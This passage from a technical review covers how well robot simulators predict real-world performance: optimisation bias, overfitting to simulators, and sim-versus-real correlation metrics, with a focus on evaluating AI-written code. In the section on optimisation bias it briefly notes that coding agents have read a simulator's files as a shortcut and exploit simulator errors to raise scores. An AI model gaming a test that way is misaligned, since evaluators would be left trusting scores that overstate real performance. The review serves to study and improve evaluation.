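On both routes, the real drone strayed about 2.4 times as far on average as the simulated one. Whether this matters depends on how far the drone is allowed to stray. The simulation correctly predicts that it will stay within five metres of the line. It also predicts that the drone will almost always stay within two metres, but the real drone spent roughly a sixth to a fifth of its time outside that limit. Vanderbilt University's summary of the study says the flights were within safe limits of about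 two metres, but that is true only of the average distance.

The most obvious mismatch was that the simulated drone always faced the same way, while the real autopilot turned the drone towards each waypoint. This affected the network's estimate of the wind, which was relative to the drone's body: a wind that pushes on the left side of a drone facing north pushes on the right side when it faces south. Coursey and colleagues also trained a neural network on simulated flights to predict the drone's next state. Its predictions for the real flights were worst when the drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated one.

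Adding more wind or sensor noise would not have corrected this false assumption about the autopilot, but the study doesn't show how much of the extra deviation the heading caused. The real drone also differed from the simulated one in model and low-level control software, and it didn't stray much further when flying south. Coursey and colleagues left the heading correction for future work, and only a new comparison after that correction could show how much of the gap remains.

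### Too little noise and too much

An early experiment found problems with adding a lot of noise when the right amount is unknown. Evaluators may do this because they expect code that works in a harsh simulator to work in reality. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) worked with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They measured how its sensors and motors behaved, built a simulator from the measurements, and used artificial evolution to produce controllers. The computer started with 64 random neural networks, scored them in simulation, and repeatedly bred variations of the better ones.

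The researchers evolved the networks in simulation with no noise, with about as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that amount. Some networks had to avoid obstacles and others had to find a lamp. For each task and noise level, the researchers ran the evolution five times, loaded the resulting networks onto the real robot, and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

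| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Finding the lamp | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Measured noise gave the closest match on both tasks, but each average covers only five controllers, the marks are subjective, and the results overlap. For example, one lamp-finder evolved without noise scored 8, while two evolved with measured noise scored 6. The individual failures are more convincing because the researchers could explain them.

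One network that was evolved without noise avoided obstacles by always turning exactly 90 degrees, which took the simulated robot around the room in an endless loop. The real robot never turned exactly the same angle twice, so it wandered off this path. Because the network couldn't detect obstacles on one side, the robot then began hitting them.

One lamp-finder evolved with double noise had the opposite problem, because it needed more noise than the real robot had. The light sensor on each side drove the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received slightly too little light to turn the wheels. In simulation, the heavy noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold together, and the robot moved forward. This didn't happen on the real robot, so it jittered from side to side, made very slow progress, and sometimes backed into the wall. It scored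 2 for correspondence, the lowest mark in the experiment.

The researchers also suggested that extra noise might mask a simulator's inaccuracies, an idea similar to the one behind domain randomisation, but they found only inconclusive support for this. They used a very simple robot that they considered unusually easy to simulate, and even then they had trouble modelling how two uses of the same light sensors interfered with each other.

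A program can depend on noise without having evolved under it. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, studied a language model that controlled a robot arm live, choosing one action at a time. The model had 20 moves to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which block others. It had to find the right order by trial and error. In a simulated version, the researchers sometimes reversed the reported result of the model's last move, so that a part that had moved appeared not to have.

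With accurate reports, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it solved about 66%, and its success rate fell at higher noise levels. Each noise level had 30 trials, so successes rose from 7 to about 20, an increase that chance alone is unlikely to explain.

The likely reason is that false reports made the model repeat itself less. The noise didn't improve its reasoning about the puzzle. With accurate reports, the model repeated a sequence of at least three moves within a trial in about 80% of trials. At the 40% noise level, this share was about a quarter lower.

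Zenkri and Brock began the simulations because they had seen a similar pattern on a physical robot. In those physical trials, OpenAI's o1 reached 80% success after 11 moves with camera images and after 15 with an exact description of each part's position. It misread the result of about 22% of its moves with images, compared with 5% with the description. With only ten trials per condition, the difference in the number of moves could be due to chance. Both models are now old, and the researchers don't claim that newer ones behave the same way.

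Written code could show a similar effect. If a program misses an object and then tries to grip it again at the same coordinates, it will keep failing without noise, but a small error in the next camera reading might shift the gripper enough to succeed. Adding noise can therefore make a test easier for some programs. To find out whether code depends on noise, an evaluator has to run it at several noise levels, including zero.

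### Faults that a simple simulator can catch

Many programming mistakes don't depend on detailed physics, so a crude simulator can expose them. In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018) examined 228 bugs that had been fixed in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, planes and ground vehicles. They found that most of the bugs were not difficult to reproduce in simulation, contrary to their expectations.

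Only 10 of the 228 bugs required physical hardware, and four of those affected lights or sounds. Another 13 appeared only when several events happened at once. Just 22 depended on the environment, such as wind, obstacles or unreliable sensors. In one typical bug, a missing line of code made a command to release the parachute also start a motor test. Anyone who sent that command in a simulator would have seen the motor start, even without wind, sensor noise or accurate aerodynamics.

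More of the bugs depended on software settings than on the environment. Eighty-one, over a third, appeared only with particular settings. This suggests that testing AI-written code with more commands and configurations may sometimes reveal more faults than adding another kind of noise.

We can't tell from this study what share of real failures a simulator would predict. Timperley and colleagues judged most of the bugs by reading the fixes and only sometimes ran the faulty code. For many bugs, they couldn't tell whether developers had first noticed them in simulation or in the field. If most were first noticed in simulation, it would be unsurprising that simulation can reproduce them. They counted each bug once, although one fault that occurs only on hardware could cause more crashes than dozens of minor ones. The bugs also came from mature software and may differ from those in code that a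 language model has just written.

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) used fuzzing to test a search-and-rescue drone system in simulation. Fuzzing means running a program with many varied inputs to see what breaks it. The researchers simulated 11,160 flights, changing the timing of commands and, in some flights, adding wind, GPS error and compass interference. The tests revealed eight real faults and raised three false alarms. The developers had found only one of the eight faults in 18 months of ordinary testing, which had included both simulation and field flights.

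Some of these faults depended on timing. If a pilot requested a certain flight mode within a second of starting take-off, the request failed every time. Between one and five seconds it failed 65% of the time, and after that it always worked. Another fault appeared when GPS noise caused the drone to change mode unexpectedly. So injected noise can reveal mistakes even when it doesn't accurately reproduce real GPS error.

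The system's lead software architect inspected the logs to separate the genuine faults from the false alarms. All three false alarms occurred because the rules for judging each flight treated a normal mode change as an error. A simulated failure was therefore a good reason to look for a fault, but it did not prove that one existed.

Passing in simulation is weaker evidence. *HIFuzz* (2023), another study of drone testing, describes a take-off bug that troubled its developers for several months. The bug appeared in about one in seven real take-offs but never in the simulator. At that rate, ten real take-offs would have a 79% chance of revealing it.

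## Why code tuned in a simulator can score too high

A pass in simulation is even weaker evidence when the code was also developed using that simulator. A coding agent typically runs its program, edits it in response to failures, and keeps the changes that raise the score. Some of these changes would also help on a real robot, but the rest suit only the random conditions that happened to come up or errors in the simulator. The best score from development therefore tends to overstate how good the program is, even when the simulator injects noise.

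### Picking a winner by luck

Suppose an agent writes twelve programs, each of which truly succeeds half the time. It tests each one ten times in random wind and submits the program with the highest score. The programs score 5 out of 10 on average, but some score higher by chance. The chance that a given program scores 6 or less is 0.828, so the chance that all twelve do is 0.828¹² ≈ 0.10, and the chance that at least one scores 7 or more is about 0.90. Over many repetitions, the highest score would average about 7.5.

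The best score in this example would be too high even if the simulator copied reality perfectly, because it is the highest of several noisy scores and is treated as a fair measurement. More testing reduces the overstatement, with the best score averaging about 58% at 100 tests per program and about 53% at 1,000. Trying more programs increases it. If an agent tested 100 such programs ten times each, the best score would average about 8.75 out of 10.

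Real programs differ in quality, so the top scorer is usually better than average as well as lucky. Successive drafts also share code, so luck raises the top score less than it would among twelve unrelated programs. The example shows the direction of the error, but its size in practice depends on how much the agent searches and how many tests each draft gets.

Whether a score is too high also depends on how the evaluator counts runs. Anthropic's vehicle test counts every launch, including the early failures, so it doesn't select a lucky best run. If an evaluator instead counts a task as done when a model reaches the baseline in at least one of ten runs, only the best run matters, and a model with a 20% chance per run would pass 89% of the time. Similar luck may explain why some of the failed sessions in ControlHarbor had passed on the practice seeds.

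### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) formalize this effect in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote about learned policies, but the mathematics applies equally to written programs.

Let θ stand for a candidate program and ξ for one random draw of the simulator's conditions, such as a mass, a friction and a delay. J(θ, ξ) is the program's expected score under those conditions. The developer can't test every possible draw, so they average over n of them:

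Ĵₙ(θ) = [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)] / n

The simulation optimisation bias is then:

bias = E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

E means the average over all possible random draws. The first term is the score a developer expects to see after picking the best program for n particular draws. The second is the best average score any program could achieve across all draws. In the example above, the first is 7.5 and the second is 5, so the bias is 2.5.

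The bias can't be negative. On any n draws, the winner scores at least as high as the truly best program, because otherwise it wouldn't have won. The truly best program's score on those draws equals its true performance on average, so the winner's score must on average be at least that high. If the winner isn't the truly best program, its score overstates its own performance by even more than the bias.

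Muratore and colleagues also prove that adding another randomly drawn set of conditions never raises the expected best score, because code is less likely to suit 31 sets by luck than 30. Their example is a person in a catapult who wants to fly as low as possible but doesn't know whether the planet is Mars or Venus. Tuning the catapult's spring on 30 random draws of the planet still left a bias of about 0.9 metres.

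They then tested learned policies on two laboratory machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball in the centre and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. Each policy had 40 trials with the ball and 10 with the pole. All the policies had trained with simulated sensor noise. Those that had trained with a single fixed set of physical properties solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. Policies that had trained with varying physical properties worked on hardware in most cases. Training with sensor noise alone hadn't stopped the first group from fitting one version of the machine.

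### Errors that fresh draws leave in place

The inequality compares some draws from a simulator with all possible draws from the same simulator. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the real machine lies within the simulator's range, which nobody can guarantee. It helps to split the total overstatement into two parts:

best simulated score − real score = (best simulated score − score on fresh draws) + (score on fresh draws − real score)

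The first bracket is the part of the error due to luck. If the agent in the example stops editing and an evaluator runs its chosen program on another 100 random draws, the score will be about 50%, and this part disappears. The second bracket is the simulator's own error for that program. New draws don't reduce it because they come from the same simulator.

Optimisation makes the second part worse too. If the twelve programs all succeed half the time on a real robot, but the simulator consistently overrates six of them by 20 points and underrates the other six by 20, the simulator is accurate on average. An agent that tests each program in it a million times and picks the best will still always pick an overrated one and report a 70% success rate. So an evaluator who shows that a simulator is accurate for ordinary programs can't assume it is equally accurate for programs tuned inside it.

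Similarly, agents' scores in *RLE-BENCH* held up on the kind of task they had practised but fell when the grader added unfamiliar disturbances.

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, credits Koos and colleagues with suggesting in 2010 that the best solutions in simulation often rely on effects that the simulator models badly. For example, navigation agents have learned to slide along simulated walls. Coding agents have found a more direct shortcut by reading a simulator's files. But an agent can exploit a simulator's errors without looking for them, because it tends to keep any change that raises the score, whether or not the effect behind the improvement exists in the physical world.

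### Robot swarms whose software was designed in simulation

The closest older parallel comes from swarm robotics, in which many simple robots work together, usually all running the same program. Researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles have computers design that program by trying a very large number of candidates in a simulator. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways of doing this for a swarm of 20 e-pucks, which are wheeled robots seven centimetres across. In one task, the robots had to gather on one of two black patches. In the other, they had to make trips between food sources and a nest.

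One method, EvoStick, evolves a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into wheel speeds. The other, Vanilla, can only combine twelve ready-made modules, such as "move towards the light" and "the floor is black", into a program with at most four behaviours. Each method could use up to 200,000 simulated runs to find a good program. EvoStick performed better than Vanilla in simulation but worse on the real robots, which is called a rank reversal.

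The two methods also used different search algorithms, which might have explained the result. To check, the researchers combined EvoStick's type of network with Vanilla's search algorithm. The combination never beat EvoStick, so the algorithm wasn't the source of Vanilla's advantage. More likely, Vanilla did better because a program made from a few fixed modules lacks the freedom a neural network has to fit small details of the simulator.

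People can make the same mistake when they write code by hand. In *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (2014), the Brussels group recruited five swarm-robotics researchers. Each had four hours to program the e-pucks for a task they had just seen, testing in the simulator but never on a robot. Their code scored well in simulation but poorly on the robots. The next day, each worked on a different task using only Vanilla's modules, and the results on the robots were the best of any method in the study. Vanilla came second, ahead of EvoStick and the code the researchers had written without restrictions.

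This experiment is a good match for AI-written code because a programmer revised code against a simulator. But it is small, with one person per task in each condition. Everyone worked without restrictions first and with modules second, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. Modules also didn't always help. On a task where the robots had to spread out while staying connected, Vanilla performed poorly on hardware and EvoStick did better.

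*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test, which compared nine ways of evolving neural networks on five tasks and produced ten networks per method and task. Every method used injected noise and random starting positions. In simulation, all nine clearly beat a control program that made the robots wander at random. On real robots, they were only slightly better than random wandering, and the differences seen between the methods in simulation disappeared.

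The wandering program performed about the same in simulation and on real robots. Hasselmann and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that the evolved networks had overfitted, meaning they relied on details of the simulation that don't carry over to real robots. That is probably right, but random wandering may also be unusually insensitive to the simulator's faults. The researchers noticed that simulated robots slipped past each other and along walls, while real ones got stuck. This would matter most for programs that bring many robots together, as several of the tasks required.

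Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) report that, beyond some point, further optimisation in simulation makes performance on the real robots worse, which they call "overdesign". An AI agent with 12 official launches has much less opportunity to fit a simulator's details than a search with 200,000 runs. But the agent learns more from each run because it can read logs and reason about them, and an agent with unlimited access to a simulator could search for far longer.

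### Testing in a second simulator

Code that fits one simulator too closely should do worse in a different one. To test this, Ligot and Birattari built a second simulator in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*. They adjusted its noise by trial and error until it reproduced the results from the real e-pucks, including EvoStick's loss. The second simulator was no more complex than the first, so a program can lose performance in a different environment even if that environment is no more complex.

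*On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) then tested whether this second simulator could forecast real results more generally. The study used 1,021 control programs from seven earlier studies, covering 45 tasks and 18 design methods, all with scores from real e-pucks. It ran each program in the simulator used to design it and in the second one. The second simulator differed only in having three times as much wheel noise, 18 times as much light-sensor noise, and robots that failed to locate a neighbour 90% of the time instead of 85%.

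The table gives the median difference between the forecast and the real score, as a percentage of the real score. (The paper reports squared errors, so these figures are square roots.)

| Origin of the control program | Error in the original simulator | Error in the second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved neural networks | about 510% | 100% |
| Automatically combined modules | 32% | 30% |
| Human designers | 28% | 24% |
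| All programs | 100% | 51% |

The second simulator made little difference for most programs but a large one for the neural networks, which had fitted the first simulator most closely. AI-written code is closer in form to the human programs than to the neural networks, which suggests that its errors may be nearer to 28% than to 510%. But none of the 1,021 programs came from a language model, and the size of the errors probably depends on how long an agent spends tuning the code.

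Rankings improved less. Ligot and Birattari compared 43,520 pairs of programs and checked whether each simulator correctly predicted which program did better on real robots. The original simulator was right 47% of the time and the second 54%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The second simulator was right for 67% of pairs from different families, such as a neural network and a set of modules, but only 46% of pairs from the same family. Part of the problem is that most programs were scored on only one real run, so even a perfect forecast would misjudge many pairs.

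The second simulator gave better forecasts because nobody had tuned the programs in it, not because it was more realistic. Ligot and Birattari tested this by designing 80 new programs, half in each simulator, and running them all on real robots. Programs that EvoStick designed in the original simulator lost 81% of their simulated score on the robots, and those it designed in the second simulator lost 86%. For a module-based method called Chocolate, the losses were 29% and 25%. The second simulator therefore lost its advantage once a design method tuned programs in it.

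Ligot and Birattari also ran each program in simulators with randomly chosen noise levels and took the median score, which avoids the need to find one ideal second simulator. Ten such simulators gave about as accurate a forecast as 500, and all of these forecasts were better than the original simulator's. But the researchers had used earlier results from real robots to set the range of noise levels, so someone with no hardware data might choose a less useful range.

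### A classroom test of code written with AI help

*Impact of LLM-Assisted Coding in Creativity and Robustness of Robot Controllers* (Baldini, Braccini and Roli, 2025) applied the same idea to code that people wrote with a language model. Thirteen students at the University of Bologna had three hours to program a simulated robot to find a black line on the floor and follow it quickly. Seven could use Microsoft's Copilot through its website, and six worked without it. All could test their code on three tracks, shaped like a figure of eight, a heart and a hexagon.

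The researchers then ran each program 100 times on each of those tracks and on two tracks the students had never seen. They repeated all the runs with five times as much noise, which served as the second simulator. On average, the group without Copilot did better on every track. The Copilot group had the best scores on the three practice tracks but lost this lead on the unseen tracks. When the noise increased, the Copilot group's scores dropped, while the other group's stayed roughly stable.

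We would expect this pattern if Copilot had helped some students fit their code to the practice conditions, but the evidence is weak. Although the 100 runs per track measure each program precisely, there were only 13 programs, and a few students in each group failed to produce a working controller. One or two different students could have changed the averages considerably. Baldini and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and name the small sample as a limitation.

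The study also tested programs under fivefold simulated noise rather than on physical robots, so a program that failed might still work well on a real robot with less noise. Copilot in May 2025 was very different from a current coding agent. It saw only the code that students uploaded, and the students ran the simulator themselves, so the study doesn't measure what happens when a model tests and revises its own work. The study could have understated the problem, since a model that runs its own tests can optimise for longer, or overstated it, since newer models may write more robust code.

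It also found that the Copilot group's programs resembled one another significantly more than the other group's did. If a model's programs share an approach, they may also depend on the same simulator error, so agreement among ten of them would be weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent programs.

### What held-out conditions and a second simulator can repair

Held-out conditions remove the luck from a score if the agent chooses its program before the test. An agent that submits twelve programs to the final test and reports the best result will again score 7.5 out of 10. Scores also inflate, more slowly, if an agent sees its held-out score, edits the code and tries again, because the held-out conditions become practice conditions. An evaluator can avoid this by having the agent commit to one program, running it on newly drawn conditions and reporting the result whatever it is.

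A second simulator can also expose code that depends on a peculiarity of the first. Changing the noise was enough to expose many of the evolved networks, but it would not expose a program that relies on a mistake both simulators share, such as treating every object as rigid. A simulator with a different physics engine and separately written sensor code would catch more of these errors. But engineers who build simulators tend to make similar simplifications, and a second simulator is most likely to miss code that relies on those.

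A drop in the second simulator is also hard to use to predict real performance. If a program succeeds 80% of the time in one simulator and 50% in the other, the program depends on something that differs between them, but the real robot could resemble either one or neither, and the second simulator may be too harsh. For the swarm programs, the second simulator's forecasts were still typically off by half of the real score.

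Avoiding this problem takes some tests on hardware, though perhaps not many. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) describes a method that runs a few candidate programs on the real robot during development and uses the results to estimate which kinds of program the simulator predicts well. The search can then favour high-scoring programs of those kinds, which makes it less likely to settle on one that works only in simulation.

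## How to measure whether simulated scores match real ones

An evaluator with access to a robot can check a simulator directly with a paired test, which runs the same programs under matched conditions in simulation and on the robot. The evaluator can then use several measures of how closely the simulated and real scores agree, and a simulator can do very well on one measure and very badly on another.

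### Correlation, rank correlation and rank violations

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed judging simulators by the sim-versus-real correlation (SRCC). This is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. If program i scores Sᵢ in simulation and Rᵢ in reality, and the averages over all N programs are S̄ and R̄, then:

SRCC = Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[ Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² ]

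The result is 1 if a plot of real against simulated scores gives a rising straight line, −1 if it gives a falling straight line, and 0 if the scores have no linear relationship.

Spearman's rank correlation ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only their order. If dᵢ is the difference between a program's rank in simulation and its rank in reality, and no programs tie, then:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [N(N² − 1)]

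This treats every swap of neighbouring programs as equally bad, even if one swap involves two nearly identical programs and another involves a good program and a poor one. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes the size of the mistake into account. For each pair of programs, the violation is the difference between their real scores if simulation puts them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise:

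MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

The metric is the average, over all programs, of the worst ranking mistake involving each one. Lower is better, and zero means simulation put every pair of programs in the right order.

Here is an invented example with four programs:

| Program | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 92% |
| C | 60% | 95% |
| D | 70% | 94% |

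The SRCC has a numerator of 0.01375 and a denominator of 0.01475, so the correlation is 0.93. Only C and D are in the wrong order, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. Their real scores differ by 0.1, so each has a worst violation of 0.1. A and B have none, so the MMRV is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05.

The simulator overstates average success by about 45 points (92.75% against 47.5%), even though all three results look good. Correlation doesn't reflect this error, because it stays the same when every simulated score is raised by the same amount or scaled down by the same factor. Forecasting a success rate therefore also requires the average gap between simulated and real scores, and an estimate of how much that gap varies between programs.

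The narrow range of simulated scores also makes programs hard to tell apart. In this example, one point of simulated success corresponds to about nine points of real success. An evaluator would need over 4,000 simulated attempts per program before the one-point difference between C and D reached two standard errors, and the simulation would still rank them in the wrong order.

MMRV distinguishes some cases that rank correlation can't. If simulation had swapped A and B instead of C and D, the rank correlation would still be 0.8, but the MMRV would double to 0.10 because A and B are further apart in reality. If a simulator were so easy that every program scored 100%, the MMRV in this example would be 0.225, while the rank correlation would be undefined because its formula divides by zero.

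### Nine navigation policies in a real room and its copy

Kadian and colleagues asked whether results from the 2019 AI Habitat Challenge, a contest held entirely in simulation, would carry over to a robot. Simulated agents in the contest had to find their way to a given point indoors. The simulator, Habitat, let researchers test an agent far faster than a robot could move.

The researchers trained nine policies for the same task. Some used colour images, some used a depth camera, and some estimated depth from colour images. The policies also differed in their simulator settings during training. The robot was a LoCoBot, a small wheeled machine that moved 25 centimetres or turned 30 degrees at each step. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

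The researchers arranged a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three ways, with increasing numbers of cardboard obstacles. They scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera and loaded the scan into Habitat. Each policy then drove five routes in each arrangement, three times per route, both on the robot and in the simulated copy, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

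With the 2019 challenge settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, so their simulated scores were too close together to reflect their large differences on the robot. The researchers also used SPL, a score that gives full credit for reaching the goal by the shortest route, less for a detour and none for a failure. The correlation for SPL was higher, at 0.60, but simulation still put nine of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

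One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. An agent that drove into a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. Some policies had learned to exploit the sliding. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, so a slide around a corner could count as a shortcut through the wall.

The researchers then searched for better settings by testing 22 combinations, with sliding on or off and injected motor noise varied from zero to its full measured size in steps of a tenth. The best combination had no sliding and no motor noise. It raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from nine to five.

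| Sensor | Motor noise in training | Sliding in training | Real SPL | Simulated SPL, challenge settings | Simulated SPL, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | none | on | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Depth | half | off | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | full | off | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Estimated depth | none | on | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Estimated depth | half | off | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
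| Estimated depth | full | off | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Colour | none | on | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Colour | half | off | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | full | off | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The individual scores show errors that the correlations don't. Under the challenge settings, the simulator overrated the last two colour policies by 17 and 25 points, although both had trained without sliding and so couldn't have learned to exploit it. Sliding probably helped them anyway, by keeping them from getting stuck when they hit something. It would also help a written program with a poor obstacle detector, whether or not its author knew about the flaw.

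Under the best settings, six of the nine simulated scores are within four points of the real ones. The other three, which belong to the policies that estimate depth from colour images, are 8 to 16 points too low. The simulator seems to have underestimated this kind of perception, so someone using it to choose between a depth camera and a colour camera with estimated depth could have overestimated the depth camera's advantage.

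### Noise that made the forecast worse

The best setting had no motor noise, which is surprising because the noise model came from measurements of the robot. The developers of its control software, PyRobot, had tracked its movements with motion-capture cameras. For each command, the simulator drew a random displacement from a bell curve fitted to those measurements. Kadian and colleagues conclude that this noise model may not have matched the conditions in their room. One possible reason is that the simulator drew a new error for every step, which left out any constant bias such as a slight pull to the left. Adding the measured noise made this simulator a worse predictor, and the researchers could only discover that by comparing simulated runs with runs on the real robot.

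The result doesn't mean that developers should train without noise. When Jakobi and colleagues experimented with small wheeled robots, the controllers that evolved under measured noise behaved most consistently in simulation and reality. Jakobi and colleagues varied the noise during development, while Kadian and colleagues varied it during the test and kept the nine policies fixed. The best policy on the real robot had trained with full motor noise, but the best of the colour policies had trained without noise. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of training noise, because the policies that trained without it also trained with sliding.

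When a coding agent writes and debugs a program in the same noisy simulator that scores it, the noise affects both the program's development and its score. An evaluator can separate the two effects by scoring the finished program at several noise levels. Hardware results, if available, can then show which level best predicts real performance.

The correlation of 0.844 is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best of 22 configurations and reported its correlation for the same nine policies they had used to choose it. This is the same problem as simulation optimisation bias, except that the researchers tuned the simulator instead of the program. Some of the improvement is surely real, since switching off sliding corrected a known mistake and there were only two settings to adjust. But by the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.844 across only nine policies is compatible with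 a true value from about 0.41 to 0.97, even before allowing for the search. A stronger test would fix the settings first and then try them on new policies.

### Recent results for robot arms

Since 2025, several groups have reported high correlations for learned policies that control robot arms.

*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) built a very large collection of simulated rooms and compared policies' scores there with results from RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories test policies on real robots. The robotics company X Square Robot made careful copies of eight real tasks for the benchmark described in its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026). *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) generated simulated scenes from panoramic photographs. *DREAM* reconstructed real workspaces from video, and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for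 VLA Evaluation* compared three existing simulators using the same five policies.

| Study | What the correlation compares | Real trials | Pearson correlation | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Policies, picking up objects | 752 in total | 0.96 | Rank correlation 0.98 |
| X Square Robot | Five general tasks, one policy | Not comparable | 0.96 | Doesn't apply |
| X Square Robot | All eight tasks, one policy | Not comparable | 0.74 | Doesn't apply |
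| *DREAM* | Three policies, on each of two tasks | 15 per policy and task | 0.98 and 0.99 | MMRV 0 on both |
| Lu and colleagues | Four policies, in familiar and new conditions | 20 per configuration | 0.91 | Order mostly preserved |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | Five policies, in each of three simulators | 5 per policy, task and type of change | 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79 | MMRV 0.128, 0.060 and 0.030 |

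These figures don't all measure the same thing. X Square Robot tested a single policy, so its correlation shows whether tasks that are hard for that policy in reality are also hard in simulation, not whether the simulator ranks different policies correctly. The company still uses the benchmark to compare policies. In one comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra steered simulated arms live and succeeded in 36% of attempts, against 34% for the company's own best policy. The correlation across tasks gives no reason to expect that two-point lead to hold on real arms.

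X Square Robot's examples also show how a simulated score can be roughly right for the wrong reason. When the policy had to put a spoon in a bowl, it succeeded every time in reality and 80% of the time in simulation. But the real robot usually picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one needed about ten. When the policy had to place a pair of glasses on a shelf, it succeeded in 70% of real trials and none of the simulated ones. A failed attempt could fold the legs of the glasses, and the policy couldn't recover from that, so retrying didn't make up for the simulator's errors as it had with the spoon. A written program with a retry loop might also make up for such errors, while one that closes the gripper once and moves on would expose them immediately.

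The comparison of three simulators gives the lowest correlations, and it is probably the most informative of these studies because it uses the same policies and real results for all three. The study varied the scenes by changing the camera image or lighting, moving the objects, rewording the instructions, or introducing unfamiliar objects. The simulator VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly when the instructions changed (a rank correlation of 1), but its rank correlation was 0 when the images or lighting changed. A simulator's overall correlation can therefore be a poor guide to how well it predicts real results under a particular kind of disturbance.

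The researchers also checked whether each disturbance did a realistic amount of damage. If a policy's success rate under disturbance d is S_d, and its best and worst rates across the disturbances are S_best and S_worst, its sensitivity to d is:

sensitivity = (S_best − S_d) / (S_best − S_worst)

Disturbances score from 0 (least harmful) to 1 (most harmful). On real robots, unfamiliar objects did the most damage and moved objects came second. REALM, the simulator with the highest correlation, reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, moved objects did by far the most damage. Evaluators could compare the order for injected noise in the same way. If gusts hurt a drone program more than GPS errors do in simulation, but less in reality, at least one of the two disturbances has the wrong strength in the simulation.

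The researchers also trained the policies on a few demonstrations recorded in REALM before testing them there. Ten demonstrations per task improved the agreement between simulated and real results. With 20, the policies' simulated sensitivities matched the real ones less well than with no demonstrations, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the simulator.

### Why high correlations can be easy to get

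A correlation depends on which programs the researchers include. In the invented example, the correlation for all four programs is 0.93. Without A, the weakest, it drops to 0.79. Without A and B it is −1, because only C and D are left and their simulated scores put them in the wrong order. The simulator hasn't changed, but the comparison has become harder, because it is much harder to choose between two good programs than to tell a good one from a hopeless one.

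Researchers often deliberately include policies that vary widely in performance. *DREAM*, for instance, trained an extra type of policy from scratch to widen the range. This is sensible for showing that a simulator can detect large differences, but it provides less evidence about whether the simulator could rank the latest models from three leading AI companies, which may all write fairly competent code.

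*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect for a single policy. The policy ran on a real arm and in simulation with objects placed at four starting positions, and the paired results had a correlation of 0.59. Without the fourth position, which was harder than the others, the correlation fell to about −0.05. The simulation showed that one position was difficult but did not predict the smaller differences among the other three.

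A high correlation is also weaker evidence when a study compares only a few policies. Three policies have six possible orders, so a simulator that ranked them at random would be right one time in six. If the simulated and real scores followed bell curves and were unrelated, three policies would still produce a correlation of 0.98 or more about 6% of the time. *DREAM* found good agreement on two tasks, which is stronger evidence than one, but both tasks used the same three types of policy. Hickok's desktop-arm study is more convincing in this respect because five systems ranked in the same order in simulation and reality, out of 120 possible orders.

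The roughly 16 results behind Lu and colleagues' correlation aren't fully independent, because they come from four policies, each tested at four levels of difficulty, from familiar scenes and objects to new ones. Part of the correlation could come from the simulator correctly making new objects harder for every policy, which wouldn't help anyone choose between policies.

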